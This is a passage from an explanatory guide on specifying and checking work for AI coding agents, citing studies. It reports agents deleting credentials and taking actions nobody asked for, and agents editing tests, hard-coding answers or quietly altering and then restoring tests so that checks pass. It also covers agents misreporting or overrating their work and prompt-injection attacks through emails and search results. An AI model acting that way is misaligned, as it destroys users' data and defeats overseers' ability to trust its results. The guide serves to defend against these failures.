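| Approximate | Newly trained networks support the published result | Hedging strategies, including checks with trading costs and with many dimensions |
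| Blocked | Missing material rules out an exact repeat | Replaying the original training |

The report also had to state the remaining uncertainty. OpenAI suggests a ledger with an entry for each claim, giving the route Codex took, the evidence, the status and anything still in doubt. The sample entry is for the claim that a network approximates the standard Heston hedge when trading is free. Its status is "close approximate reproduction" because the original seeds and saved networks are unavailable.

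The goal set the labels in advance but did not define how close a new figure had to be to the published one to count as approximate. OpenAI does not give the differences that Codex found. A requester could set this tolerance in advance, for example by requiring prices within 1% of the published ones. If the agent chooses the tolerance after seeing its results, it can choose one that they meet.

The same approach works for writing. OpenAI turns "write docs for this feature" into a request for a page that explains the feature's lifecycle and commands and gives two examples. Codex must verify that the page builds and that every command matches the current software. Those checks don't test whether the explanation is clear, so a person still has to read it. For the commentary in the quarterly report, the specification could require every figure to match a table and every explanation of a change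 in sales to be labelled either "confirmed", with its source, or "guess". An agent could then write "we do not know why sales fell in the north" and still satisfy the specification.

### Constraints and non-goals

A non-goal is work that an agent could reasonably think is part of the task but that the requester has decided to leave out. In the latency task, keeping the public interface unchanged is a constraint, while moving the service to a new database is a non-goal, because the move might well make checkout faster. In the quarterly report, useful non-goals would be writing a forecast and correcting errors in the ledger, which the agent should only list. A non-goal is worth stating only if a conscientious agent might otherwise do the work.

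Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Overeager Coding Agents* what can happen when a harmless request doesn't state its limits. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains two junk files, some project files and an old file with the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents they tested deleted the credentials. In paired scenarios, Claude Code took unrequested actions in none of the runs when the prompt stated what the user consented to, and in 17.1% of runs when the researchers removed that statement.

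The consent statement spared agents from making the judgement that Qu and colleagues wanted to measure. That made it a nuisance for their study, but it is also the reason for a requester to include one. The 17.1% is not an everyday rate, because the researchers kept only scenarios in which an overeager agent would trigger more violations than a cautious one.

How specific the rules are also matters. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 people write short Python programs with ChatGPT-4o, an older model. A third of them started directly from a brief task description. Another third first filled in a template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer template that also covered rules that must always hold, forbidden behaviour, unusual cases and ways to break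 ties.

The programs failed an average of 21.5 of the 33 hidden tests with no template, 19.7 with the short template and 11.4 with the long one. Sensible headings therefore helped little until the template also made people write down what the program must always or never do. People without a template overestimated their program's pass rate by about 23 percentage points, while those with the long template underestimated theirs by about as much.

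The experiment can't show which headings helped, because the long template asked for permanent rules and forbidden behaviour together, and the estimated effects of the two are identical. The long template did clearly better in the simple comparison of groups, but its advantage was not statistically significant in an adjusted model after correction for multiple comparisons. Only one of the 72 programs passed every test.

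### Boundaries in text and boundaries in software

A written boundary works only if the agent reads and follows it. According to *ContextCov* (2026), the agent may overlook a written rule while it works, or put finishing the task or copying nearby code ahead of it. A boundary enforced through permissions holds in both cases. For example, an agent with read-only access to the ledger cannot change it.

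Written boundaries are still valuable, because many violations come from not knowing the rule. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that 132 of 143 proposed actions outside the permitted scope broke only rules that appeared neither in the request nor in the agent's tool results. They then repeated 128 operations tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, with a statement of scope added to each request. One statement allowed the agent to delete only files in the development environment that belonged to a user called alex and a component called auth.

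| Agent | Tasks ending with out-of-scope changes: original request | With scope statement | Correct final state: original request | With scope statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 | 0 | 25% | 94% |
| Codex | 54 | 0 | 34% | 99% |
| Qwen Code | 24 | 0 | 21% | 49% |

Qwen Code often left tasks incomplete for another reason: it tried to write to memory files it had no permission to change. Yang and colleagues derived the boundary clauses from the answer key, so the results show what a perfect clause can achieve. They did not test partial or mistaken clauses, which real requesters will often write.

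Some products have a second model approve or block each action. Yang and colleagues found that when these checkers had only the original request, they approved 67% to 92% of the actions that broke unstated rules. When they also had the scope statement, they approved 8% to 26% of out-of-scope actions. In one run with the statements, Codex's checker approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorised, usually because the effects looked small or reversible. A rule that a model enforces is therefore stronger than one that is only written down, but weaker than a fixed permission.

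In the rules-file experiment described earlier, Dhuri also placed a fixed filter between some of the agents and a simulated service. Agents behind the filter attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 steps, and the filter blocked all of them. Without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. Because of a scripting error, Dhuri could not measure how well the written rules worked without the filter. Such a filter covers only prohibitions that someone can list in advance.

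The harness can often enforce boundaries for the requester. According to OpenAI's *Codex* documentation, by default the agent has no network access and the operating system typically confines it to the current workspace. Approval rules matter too. In Qu and colleagues' tests, agents took unrequested actions at rates of 0.2% to 4.5%, depending on the model, in OpenHands, a harness that asks before continuing, and 5.4% to 27.7% in three more permissive products.

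Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) go further in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, arguing that many violations are failures to control actions, which better prompting will not fix. Their toolkit reduced unwanted behaviour by 52% in one harness and 32% in another. But it combined written guidelines with new tools, so the experiment doesn't show that the tools alone produced the improvement. Most of the models also date from 2025.

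Permissions should enforce any boundary whose breach would be harmful or hard to undo. For the quarterly report, that means giving the agent read-only access to the ledger and no means of sending email. The specification should state those limits too, so that the agent does not waste effort looking for a way around them. It should also name the exact services an agent may restart or reconfigure, since Ji and colleagues found that agents were most likely to go further than necessary when using the controls of running systems. Other boundaries can only be set in writing, such as a rule against adding a forecast to the report, because any file permission that lets the agent edit the report also lets it add a forecast.

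### How much to prescribe

OpenAI advises making a goal narrow enough to audit but broad enough for the agent to choose its next action. "Fix the failing checkout test" may be too narrow if the fault lies in other software that checkout depends on, because the agent could make the test pass with a local workaround and leave the fault in place. "Improve the whole system" is too broad because nobody could check whether the agent had done it. OpenAI prefers the goal of getting all the checkout tests to pass on the current branch without changing how the public API behaves.

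Tight boundaries can bring back the problem of a narrow goal. An agent confined to the checkout service can't repair a library outside it, even if it traces the fault there. The stop condition for a blocked agent should require it to report the faulty library and ask for access, because otherwise it has a reason to build a workaround.

OpenAI's *Follow a goal* recommends that a goal be "bigger than one prompt but smaller than an open-ended backlog". A one-line edit needs only an ordinary request, and a list of unrelated chores should be split into several goals. A stopping point can also depend on authority. In the page's example, an agent improving a set of prompts should stop when it reaches the target score or when further changes would need a product or policy decision.

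People tend to give agents much more detailed directions than they give colleagues. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to specify the same long project for a person and for an AI system. Participants usually gave the person a direction and room to explore, but gave the AI system steps, check-ins and prohibitions. One told the AI system to report at least once a day and never to make assumptions. Participants expected AI to follow instructions literally and to be poor at setting priorities. They never ran their specifications, so the study shows what people expect of agents, not whether step-by-step instructions work better.

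Steps belong in a specification when the method is itself a requirement, as when an auditor insists on a particular procedure. Otherwise, they commit the agent to a plan the requester made before anyone had looked at the problem. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises being "as broad as possible and as specific as necessary", and warns that an agent given too little detail may fail only because it guessed the wrong convention. For example, a specification needs to include a filename that another program expects, but usually not the order in which the agent opens the files.

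### A short specification that was enough

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a simple coding agent built from a 926-word specification. A language model wrote the specification, which covers the agent's commands and settings, its handling of conversations and errors, and the loop in which it calls tools and reads the results. Monperrus gave the specification to Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, with the instruction "implement the spec in a single python file". The resulting agent worked without edits. Given the same specification and instruction, it wrote a second working version of itself.

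The program was only a harness, so a language model still did the programming when the agent "rebuilt itself". The model also supplied what the 926-word specification left out: knowledge of Python, the choice of libraries and data structures, and the organisation of the code. Monperrus recommends leaving these out, arguing that a specification should describe what a program does and not how. Earlier and smaller models failed at the task, so how long a specification needs to be depends on the model.

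How much a specification must spell out also depends on the subject. Coding agents are a familiar kind of program, so a model can fill many gaps in their description from general knowledge, but it can't supply one company's definition of revenue that way. A 926-word specification of the quarterly report would have to focus on company-specific facts.

In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap*, Monperrus manually checked two versions of a program against their specification and judged both correct. The paper treats two versions as equivalent if they pass the same tests against the specification, so they can differ in anything the specification does not mention. Monperrus advises treating unmentioned behaviour as deliberately undefined. That is safe only if the requester would accept any result there, including a slow program or confusing error messages. The paper suggests limiting specifications to 1,500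 words, but also cites Attractor, a software project whose specification runs to about 34,900. How well the method works at that length is an open question, because longer specifications are harder to verify and more likely to contradict themselves.

### Borrowing from the people who write tests for agents

Benchmark authors have long experience of writing tasks for agents, but as Bercovich (2026) points out in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, a benchmark is meant to find out whether an agent can succeed, while a prompt is meant to help it succeed. One of Bercovich's tasks asks for Windows XP to be running at its login screen, with a way to view the screen remotely. The agent must work out for itself that it needs to build a custom installation disc that answers every setup question automatically. A requester who already knew that should tell the agent.

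METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published its *Desiderata* for people writing test tasks for it. Several of the requirements make sense only for tests. Test tasks should have no published solution, whereas someone who wants real work done should give the agent any solution they can find. Scoring should be automatic, so METR suggests replacing "create a video game that humans can play" with a payment system that automated tests can check. A studio that wants a game has to arrange for people to play it.

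Other parts carry over well. METR's *Specification* calls for authors to do four things before they build a task: list the agent's resources, outline the solution steps, estimate how long a person would need, and decide on the scoring. The outline can help a requester even if the agent never sees it, because working through the steps reveals missing files and permissions.

The most useful practice to borrow is the trial in METR's *Quality Assurance*, in which someone skilled in the field who did not write the task attempts it with only the prompt and resources the agent will have. For long tasks, METR allows a shorter version in which the person reads the instructions, explores the resources, notes anything confusing or missing and briefly describes how they would proceed. If a colleague reads the draft for the quarterly report and plans to start from the sales dashboard, the requester learns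 that the draft doesn't make clear that the ledger takes priority. The reader should come from outside the finance team, because someone inside it already knows that the financial year begins in April and may not notice that the draft doesn't say so.

METR's *Implementation* page also has task authors test their scoring before any agent runs, for instance by submitting a partial or incorrect solution and checking that it gets the correct score. For the quarterly report, the requester could put a wrong regional total into last year's report and see whether the script that compares totals catches it.

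## Checking whether the task is done

A script could decide whether the quarterly report is finished by comparing regional totals with the ledger. The decision could also be made by the agent that wrote the report, a second model that reads the session record, or a grader that opens the report and judges it against written criteria.

| Judge | What it examines | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The working agent | Its own work, and whatever remains of the session in its context | Its own misreadings, and errors in anything it does not reopen |
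| A second model reading the transcript | The conversation, including the commands and results that appear there | Anything the agent never displayed, and files that changed after it displayed them |
| A grader inspecting the product | The finished files, and any sources its tools can reach | How the agent made them, and any requirement missing from the criteria |
| A script | The exact conditions that someone programmed | Everything else, such as whether the commentary makes sense |

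If nobody has written down that the financial year begins in April, all four can approve a report on the wrong months. Inspecting only the product can also miss what the agent did along the way. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) describes three coding runs in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 altered a test so that it would pass, ran it, and then restored the original. This was visible in a log of the agent's actions but not in the finished files.

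### Why agents overrate their own work

According to Anthropic, agents tend to praise their own work confidently even when a person would find it mediocre. The problem is worst in tasks such as visual design, which have no pass-or-fail test, but it also affects work with verifiable results. In Dhuri's trial of a rules file, for example, Codex CLI declared success because its own tests had passed.

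Part of the reason is that the agent relies on its memory. *Outcomes* (Nowicki and Bhat, 2026), a worked example published by Anthropic, points out that an agent that knows the criteria will still report a pass whenever it believes it has passed. It won't reopen a web page it has already cited, or notice that a quotation differs slightly from the original. Similarly, an agent that misreads the request will miss its mistake because it checks the work against its own reading.

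Language models also judge other models' work generously, so a separate evaluator is not automatically strict. But Anthropic found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make an agent critical of its own work.

### A second model that reads the transcript

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a /goal command that uses a second model to decide whether the task is done. In an example from Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, the user types the command followed by the condition "all tests in test/auth pass and the lint step is clean". (Linting automatically checks code for style faults and likely mistakes.) The condition is also the instruction, so the agent starts work immediately. After each turn, Claude Code normally sends the condition and the conversation so far to a small, fast model, which returns a verdict and a short reason.

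| Verdict | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Not yet met | The agent starts another turn, with the reason as guidance |
| Met | Claude Code clears the goal and records it as achieved |
| Impossible | Claude Code clears the goal and records it as failed, with the reason |

The evaluator doesn't run commands or open files, so the condition must be something the agent's own output can demonstrate. A test result qualifies because the agent runs the tests and the result appears in the transcript, but "the report is accurate" does not qualify. Anthropic advises users to name one measurable end state, say how the agent should prove it, and list anything that must not change along the way.

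For the quarterly report, the condition could be that the totals script prints a match for every region when run after the last edit. Without the words "after the last edit", the evaluator might accept a result from before the agent rewrote a table.

A user can also add a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns", which the evaluator judges from the conversation in the same way. If the agent replies for several turns in a row without using a tool, Claude Code ends the loop and returns control to the user. Because a session can stop before the goal is met, a user who returns to a stopped session needs to check the recorded verdict.

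The evaluator usually costs very little compared with the agent's own work. For a firmer check, a user can set up a Stop hook, which can run a script each time the agent finishes a turn. The script tests the actual files, but only for the conditions someone programmed into it.

### A grader that inspects the product

Outcomes, a feature of Anthropic's service for running agents, uses a grader with access to the files. The requester supplies a description of the product and a rubric, which is a list of criteria for judging it. According to Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, the grader works in its own context window so that the agent's choices do not influence it. It scores each criterion separately and explains what failed to the agent, which then revises the work. This process runs for up to three rounds by default and twenty at most.

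The loop can end without success. If the work still fails at the limit, the agent gets one last turn, which is not graded. If the rubric doesn't fit the product, for example because it contradicts the description, the result is "failed". Only "satisfied" means the grader approved the work.

Nowicki and Bhat warn that a grader approves everything by default, so the rubric has to require the grader to produce evidence. The table contrasts vague rubric lines with gradeable ones. The first pair comes from Anthropic, the second is adapted from Nowicki and Bhat, and the third applies the same idea to the quarterly report.

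| Vague | Gradeable |
|---|---|
| "The data looks good" | "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" |
| Check that the brief covers demand charges | Find the section on demand charges and confirm that it gives a cost per kilowatt or a share of operating costs |
| The sales figures are accurate | For each region, add up the ledger entries for April, May and June and confirm that the sum matches the report |

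A rubric line can be gradeable and still too weak. A price column full of numbers satisfies the first example even if every price is wrong. A line can also be too vague to grade fully, as when Anthropic's sample rubric for a financial model asks for growth assumptions that are "explicitly stated and reasonable". A grader can check whether the assumptions are stated, but needs a standard to judge whether they are reasonable, such as the range of growth over the past five years.

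In Nowicki and Bhat's example, an agent wrote a one-page brief on the economics of fast-charging stations for electric cars. The grader opened every cited page, searched for each quotation and checked that it supported the claim. It also compared the brief with a list of seven required topics. The run took about 13 minutes and three grading passes:

1. The draft covered five topics adequately. It gave no figure for demand charges (fees based on a customer's peak use of power), and it cited a news article for a charging company's loss where the rubric required a regulatory filing.
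2. The revision added the figure and cited a document on the regulator's website. The grader rejected the document because it was a press release that the company had filed there, and the rubric asked for an annual or quarterly report.
3. The agent found the annual report, and the grader approved the brief.

The second rejection shows the value of a precise rubric, since the task itself asked only for "named-operator economics". But the grader seems to have missed that the approved figure was out of date. It was the company's loss for 2024, although the rubric asked for the most recent annual or quarterly report and the run took place in May 2026. A company that reports every quarter would have published newer figures by then.

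A requester without a rubric can give a model a good example of the product, ask what makes it good, and turn the answer into criteria. Nowicki and Bhat also recommend describing what counts as proof rather than prescribing a command, which may not be available. They suggest listing what the grader should ignore, because it may otherwise keep sending work back over style.

*New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over ordinary repeated prompting, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. It also reports improvements of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. The 10-point gain is the best case, and the announcement gives neither the number of tasks nor the extra cost. Outcomes plausibly helps, but the gain on another company's tasks could be much larger or smaller.

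### Agreeing on the criteria before the work

Anthropic also experimented with a harness that divides a software project among three agents. A planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, and a generator writes the software. An evaluator then clicks through the running program in a browser, as a user would, and fails the work if the score for any criterion falls below its threshold.

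In the first version, the generator worked in stages called sprints. Before each sprint, it proposed what it would build and how the evaluator could verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a "sprint contract". The generator started writing code only after they agreed. One contract, for the level editor of a program for making video games, contained 27 criteria.

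Anthropic gave this harness and a single agent the same one-sentence request for the game maker. The blog post *anthropic agent harness design* gives the costs. The last row of the table comes from a later run with a simpler harness.

| Run | Time | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game maker, single agent | 20 minutes | $9 | Attractive at first sight, but the game did not respond to the player |
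| Game maker, three agents | 6 hours | $200 | A playable game with rough edges, such as a wall the player could not get past |
| Music program, simpler harness | About 4 hours | $124 | A working program, well short of professional quality |

The comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's contribution. The planner had expanded the request to 16 features, so the three agents had a more ambitious project, and each arrangement ran only once. The music program gives more direct evidence. The evaluator reported that users could not drag clips along the timeline and, in the next round, that the record button captured no sound. The generator had left out functions like these, which the specification required.

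The evaluator needed a lot of work to become useful. In early runs it found real faults, dismissed them as minor, and approved the software anyway. The engineer read its logs, found the judgements that seemed wrong, and revised its instructions over several rounds. For a job that will run only once, this may take more work than having a person check the result.

For the music program, Anthropic had moved from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, which could work without sprints, so the evaluator graded the finished build instead. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth paying for when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone. Current models are considerably stronger, so they will handle more tasks reliably without an evaluator, and adding one to those tasks would only increase the cost.

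A contract between two agents also leaves out the requester. If the planner wrongly assumes calendar quarters, the generator and evaluator may agree on good criteria for the wrong report. The requester can prevent this by reading the first contract before the work begins.

### Passing the check without doing the task

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often agents satisfy a check at the expense of the task. They changed the tests for existing coding problems so that no correct program could pass. In one version they changed a single expected answer to contradict the specification, for example from 2 to 3. In another they added a test that contradicted an existing one. They told agents to follow the specification and not to modify the tests, so an agent that passed every test had broken its instructions.

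On problems from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected answer in the tests was wrong and 54% of the time when the tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed 2.9% of the time. Some agents edited the tests, and others added a special case that returned the expected answer for the test's exact input. GPT-5 once created a value that the program treated as equal to any text.

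The instructions made a large difference on short problems. When the tests were contradictory, GPT-5 passed 92% of the time if the prompt told it to pass all tests, and 1% if the prompt told it to stop and explain any flawed test. On the larger problems, stricter wording lowered its pass rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving GPT-5 a way to hand the problem to a person lowered the rate further, to 9%, but this had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

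Newer models vary widely. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, October 2026) reports results for seven models on 20 small programming tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. For example, a function for recognising palindromes had to ignore punctuation, but one test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The instructions told the agent to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted when all tests passed.

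| Model | Runs that fitted the wrong test or edited the test file | Of those, runs that clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 120 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 of 120 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 of 120 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 of 120 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 of 120 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 of 120 | 0 |

In these runs, which Ozer and Nti call cheating, the requester had set two incompatible conditions without ranking them. The researchers then added a sentence that gave the specification priority and told the agent to leave the wrong test failing and report the conflict. With that sentence added, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further runs. This is strong evidence for telling the agent what to do about a faulty check, at least on small tasks where the conflict is easy to notice.

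Ghosh published newer figures in November 2026 for the short problems from ImpossibleBench. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 21.7% of the impossible versions, Opus 5.5 passed 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 passed 1.7%, always by writing a special case. Sonnet 5.5 had never done this in Ozer and Nti's tasks, so the rate on one set of tasks and instructions is weak evidence of the rate on another. Adding the sentence "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" reduced the number of problems on which Sonnet wrote a special case from 22 of 60 to one.

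A check can also mislead when nothing in the task is contradictory. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, from a small data reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, but not a hidden set of tests that combined those features as a real user would. They passed nearly all the visible tests but often failed many of the hidden ones, and the largest gaps between visible and hidden results grew with the size of the program.

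In the most blatant case, an agent was supposed to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into computer instructions, but it wrote a 2,900-line table of prepared answers to the visible tests. The table passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent discarded the real compiler because its visible score was lower.

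Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as "reward hacking", meaning the agent raised its score without meeting the goal, but an honest agent that struggled to make features work together would show a gap too. Either way, the requester can receive a program that passes every visible test but doesn't work.

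### Tests that reject valid work

A narrow test can also reject a good result. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. Anthropic found that the grading rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved chance and could not be repeated exactly. The score rose to 95% after corrections and a switch to a less restrictive harness, so faulty grading doesn't account for the whole increase.

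METR found a subtler fault in some of its own tasks. Under the instructions, agents had to reach a set score, but they passed only if they exceeded it. An agent that stopped at the stated target therefore failed, while one that ignored the target and kept going could pass.

Tests that check how the agent did the task are especially prone to this error. Anthropic advises against requiring a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's author did not expect. For the quarterly report, a script that requires the exact text "$4,200,000" would reject "$4.2 million", and one that requires the agent to open the ledger before the dashboard would reject a correct report from an agent that opened the dashboard first. The script should compare values within a stated tolerance.

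Anthropic recommends preparing a reference solution, a result already known to be good, and confirming that it passes every check. For example, if the board approved last year's report, the requester can run the new checking script on it. When an agent fails a task on all of many attempts, the cause is usually a fault in the task or the check.

On a long run, a faulty test wastes effort and may also lead an agent to alter correct work in order to pass. Zhong and colleagues deliberately created tests that correct work could not pass. Ghosh found an accidental case among control problems that were supposed to be sound, where one test contradicted the description and agents changed their code to fit the test.

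### Where a test gets its authority

When a check and an agent disagree, the requester needs a reason to believe the check. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) reviews 83 studies in which language models wrote or acted as test oracles, the parts of tests that decide whether an output is correct. It sorts the oracles by what someone could cite to defend their verdicts.

| Main source of authority | For total sales in the quarterly report | Studies |
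|---|---|---|
| A written specification | The finance manual's definition of revenue | 35 |
| The existing program or its tests | Whatever the reporting software calculates now | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | What the model takes revenue to mean | 17 |
| A person | The finance director's criteria for this report | 7 |
| A separate program for the same job | The total from another accounting system | 5 |
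| An earlier version of the program | The total from last year's software | 2 |
| Obvious failure | The software crashes or the file will not open | 0 |

Mughal and Bilal illustrate the difference with a function that identifies leap years. A year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400, so 1900 was not a leap year. If the function wrongly accepts 1900, a test based on the calendar rule catches the mistake. A test based on the function's current behaviour records the wrong answer as the expected one, so it passes now and will fail when somebody corrects the function.

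If an agent writes a program and then derives tests from its own code, the tests may help detect later changes, but they can't show that the program was right to begin with. In just over half of the studies, the oracle (the method for deciding whether a program's output is correct) didn't use any specification.

The source of a verdict's authority is separate from the method used to reach it. The /goal evaluator and the Outcomes grader are both models, but when they apply a requester's precise condition, the authority comes from that condition. If the rubric says only "the figures are reasonable", the authority comes from the model's own idea of what is reasonable. Mughal and Bilal's argument that some sources deserve more trust is about what can be defended, not about measured error rates. They accept that a well-tested program can be a better guide than a faulty specification.

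### Stronger checks and their limits

A requester can keep the tests where the agent cannot change them and run them on a copy of the finished work. The agent then cannot pass by editing a test, but it can still write a special case to pass one. In Ozer and Nti's study, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Kimi K3 never edited the test file.

Hidden tests are better at exposing special cases because the agent doesn't know which inputs to prepare for. However, hiding every test in ImpossibleBench lowered success on ordinary problems as well as reducing cheating to almost nothing. A sensible compromise is to let the agent use some tests and keep others for the end. The hidden tests should cover combinations of requirements, where Zhao and colleagues found most failures. Showing the agent more tests is less dependable. When they tried this, the gap between visible and hidden results fell from 35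 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler.

Asking the agent to account for its work takes little effort. Ghosh asked for a final report on "what you changed, why, and anything they should know". In all 55 runs that had passed by special-casing, the report disclosed it. Sonnet and Opus had not mentioned it in any of their 52 such runs before being asked. Other models may disclose less. In Ozer and Nti's study, only 30% of the cheating runs ended with a clear explanation, and some reports described a special case as a "compatibility value".

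Different checks can cover one another's gaps. A model judging Ghosh's runs caught all 55 special cases, while fixed rules caught 27. In a later trial, a simple counter recorded a network access attempt that the model missed. Model judges do worse on complicated work. In ImpossibleBench, they caught 86% to 89% of cheating on short problems but 42% to 65% on larger ones, sometimes because they accepted an agent's claim that it was preserving compatibility with older software.

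If two checks each miss 20% of faults and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4% of faults (20% × 20%). Errors are seldom fully independent, though. The grader in Outcomes uses the same model as the agent, so the two may share a mistaken convention, just as repeated trial runs can. Two checks are less likely to miss the same fault when they rely on different authoritative sources, such as a script that uses the ledger and an accountant who knows the company's definitions.

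Human review is the most direct way to find a mistake that every automatic check shares, but nobody can inspect everything an agent does over several days. Anthropic recommends regularly reading a sample of transcripts and comparing model graders with human experts. A small sample can easily miss a rare error. If 3 of the 60 figures in the quarterly report are wrong, a reviewer who traces 10 at random has only about a 43% chance of finding at least one error. The reviewer should start with the figures the board will use to make a decision, trace each one to the ledger, and use any remaining time to check a random sample of the rest.

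## Saying which source wins when sources disagree

A reviewer can trace a figure in the quarterly report to the ledger only because someone has decided that the ledger is right. The agent needs that decision earlier, when its sources disagree. Suppose the company's finance manual defines revenue as invoices sent, which came to $4.2 million between April and June. The sales dashboard adds up customer payments instead and shows $3.9 million for the same months. The head of sales has mentioned $4.5 million in an email, counting a large order that nobody has invoiced yet. Each figure is accurate for what it measures, but by the manual's definition the report should give revenue as $4.2 million.

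A precedence rule specifies which source the agent should believe when two disagree. Without one, the agent relies partly on a ranking its developers trained into it to protect against hostile text, and that ranking can favour the wrong source.

### The ranking that models learn

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an email assistant whose user asks it to read the latest message. The message contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to the sender, and the assistant obeys. Hiding instructions in text that an agent will read is called prompt injection. The OpenAI researchers attributed the assistant's mistake to models giving all text the same authority, like an operating system that lets every program change anything on the computer.

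An instruction hierarchy ranks the system message, which the application's developer writes, above the user's messages, and ranks both above text that tools return, such as web pages, files and search results. The ranking matters only when instructions conflict. For example, if the system message sets up an assistant to sell cars and the user asks it to speak Spanish, it should switch to Spanish. If the user tells it to sell a car for $1, it should ignore the instruction, or refuse if it has no other way to continue.

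To teach a model to combine compatible instructions from different levels, Wallace and colleagues split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different levels, and trained the model to answer as it would answer the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They also trained it to ignore every instruction it found while browsing. After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo's defence against attempts to extract its system message improved by 63%, but the model sometimes refused harmless requests.

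OpenAI now sets out the ranking in its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every instruction has an authority level, and the higher level prevails in a conflict. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec* gives the order in the first version as platform (OpenAI itself), developer, user, tool. By default, that version treated instructions inside quoted text, attachments and tool outputs as information. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the 2025 version, reports that within one level an explicit instruction beats an implicit one, and if that doesn't settle the conflict, the later instruction wins.

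The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The new text keeps a chain of command and adds a subsection, "consider context carefully". *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes this as guidance on how conversations, memories and other contextual evidence should inform the model's understanding of what people want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds them "philosophically and practically similar". The Spec describes intended behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

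### Orders and evidence

In another example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night's basketball game. One search result contains an order to email the user's conversation history to a stranger, and another contains the score, 121–105. A well-trained model ignores the order and reports the score, so its whole answer comes from the lowest-ranked text.

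Authority to give orders is therefore separate from reliability as evidence, and a source can have either one without the other.

| Source for the quarterly report | Authority to direct the agent | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The requester's message | Yes | What the requester wants, though a figure quoted from memory may be wrong |
| The project's instruction file | Yes | How the team worked when someone last updated the file |
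| The finance manual | None by default | The company's definition of revenue |
| The ledger | None by default | The amounts and dates of invoices |
| The head of sales's email | None by default | What the head of sales believed that day |

The trained ranking cannot be used to choose between the manual, the ledger and the email, because all three normally reach the agent as tool output. Training is also unlikely to make such fine distinctions possible soon. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that no published training method had gone beyond three or four levels. A general ranking could not reflect one company's arrangements anyway, since an email might be the best source on one question and worthless on another.

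The instruction file has authority, but many of its lines are descriptions written as commands. "Run the tests before you commit" is a rule, but "Use print() for progress messages" may only record what the code did when someone wrote that line.

### What agents do with an outdated file

Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 small Python projects in which the existing code consistently used one convention and the instruction file called for another. For example, the file might require print statements while every module used Python's logging library. Claude Code running Sonnet 5.5 and Codex CLI running GPT-6 Sol then each added a feature to every project. Each feature involved four or five choices of convention that the request didn't mention. The researchers used 16 kinds of choice and set up each kind in both directions, so a model's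 general preference for logging, say, could not produce the result.

Each agent worked on every project four times, for a total of 320 runs. In half of the runs, the researchers added one sentence to the user's personal instruction file, which applies to all of that user's projects. The sentence told the agent to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" wherever code and documentation disagreed, and to list every inconsistency in its final reply.

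Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the outdated file and 4.2% followed the code. With it, 91.4% followed the code.

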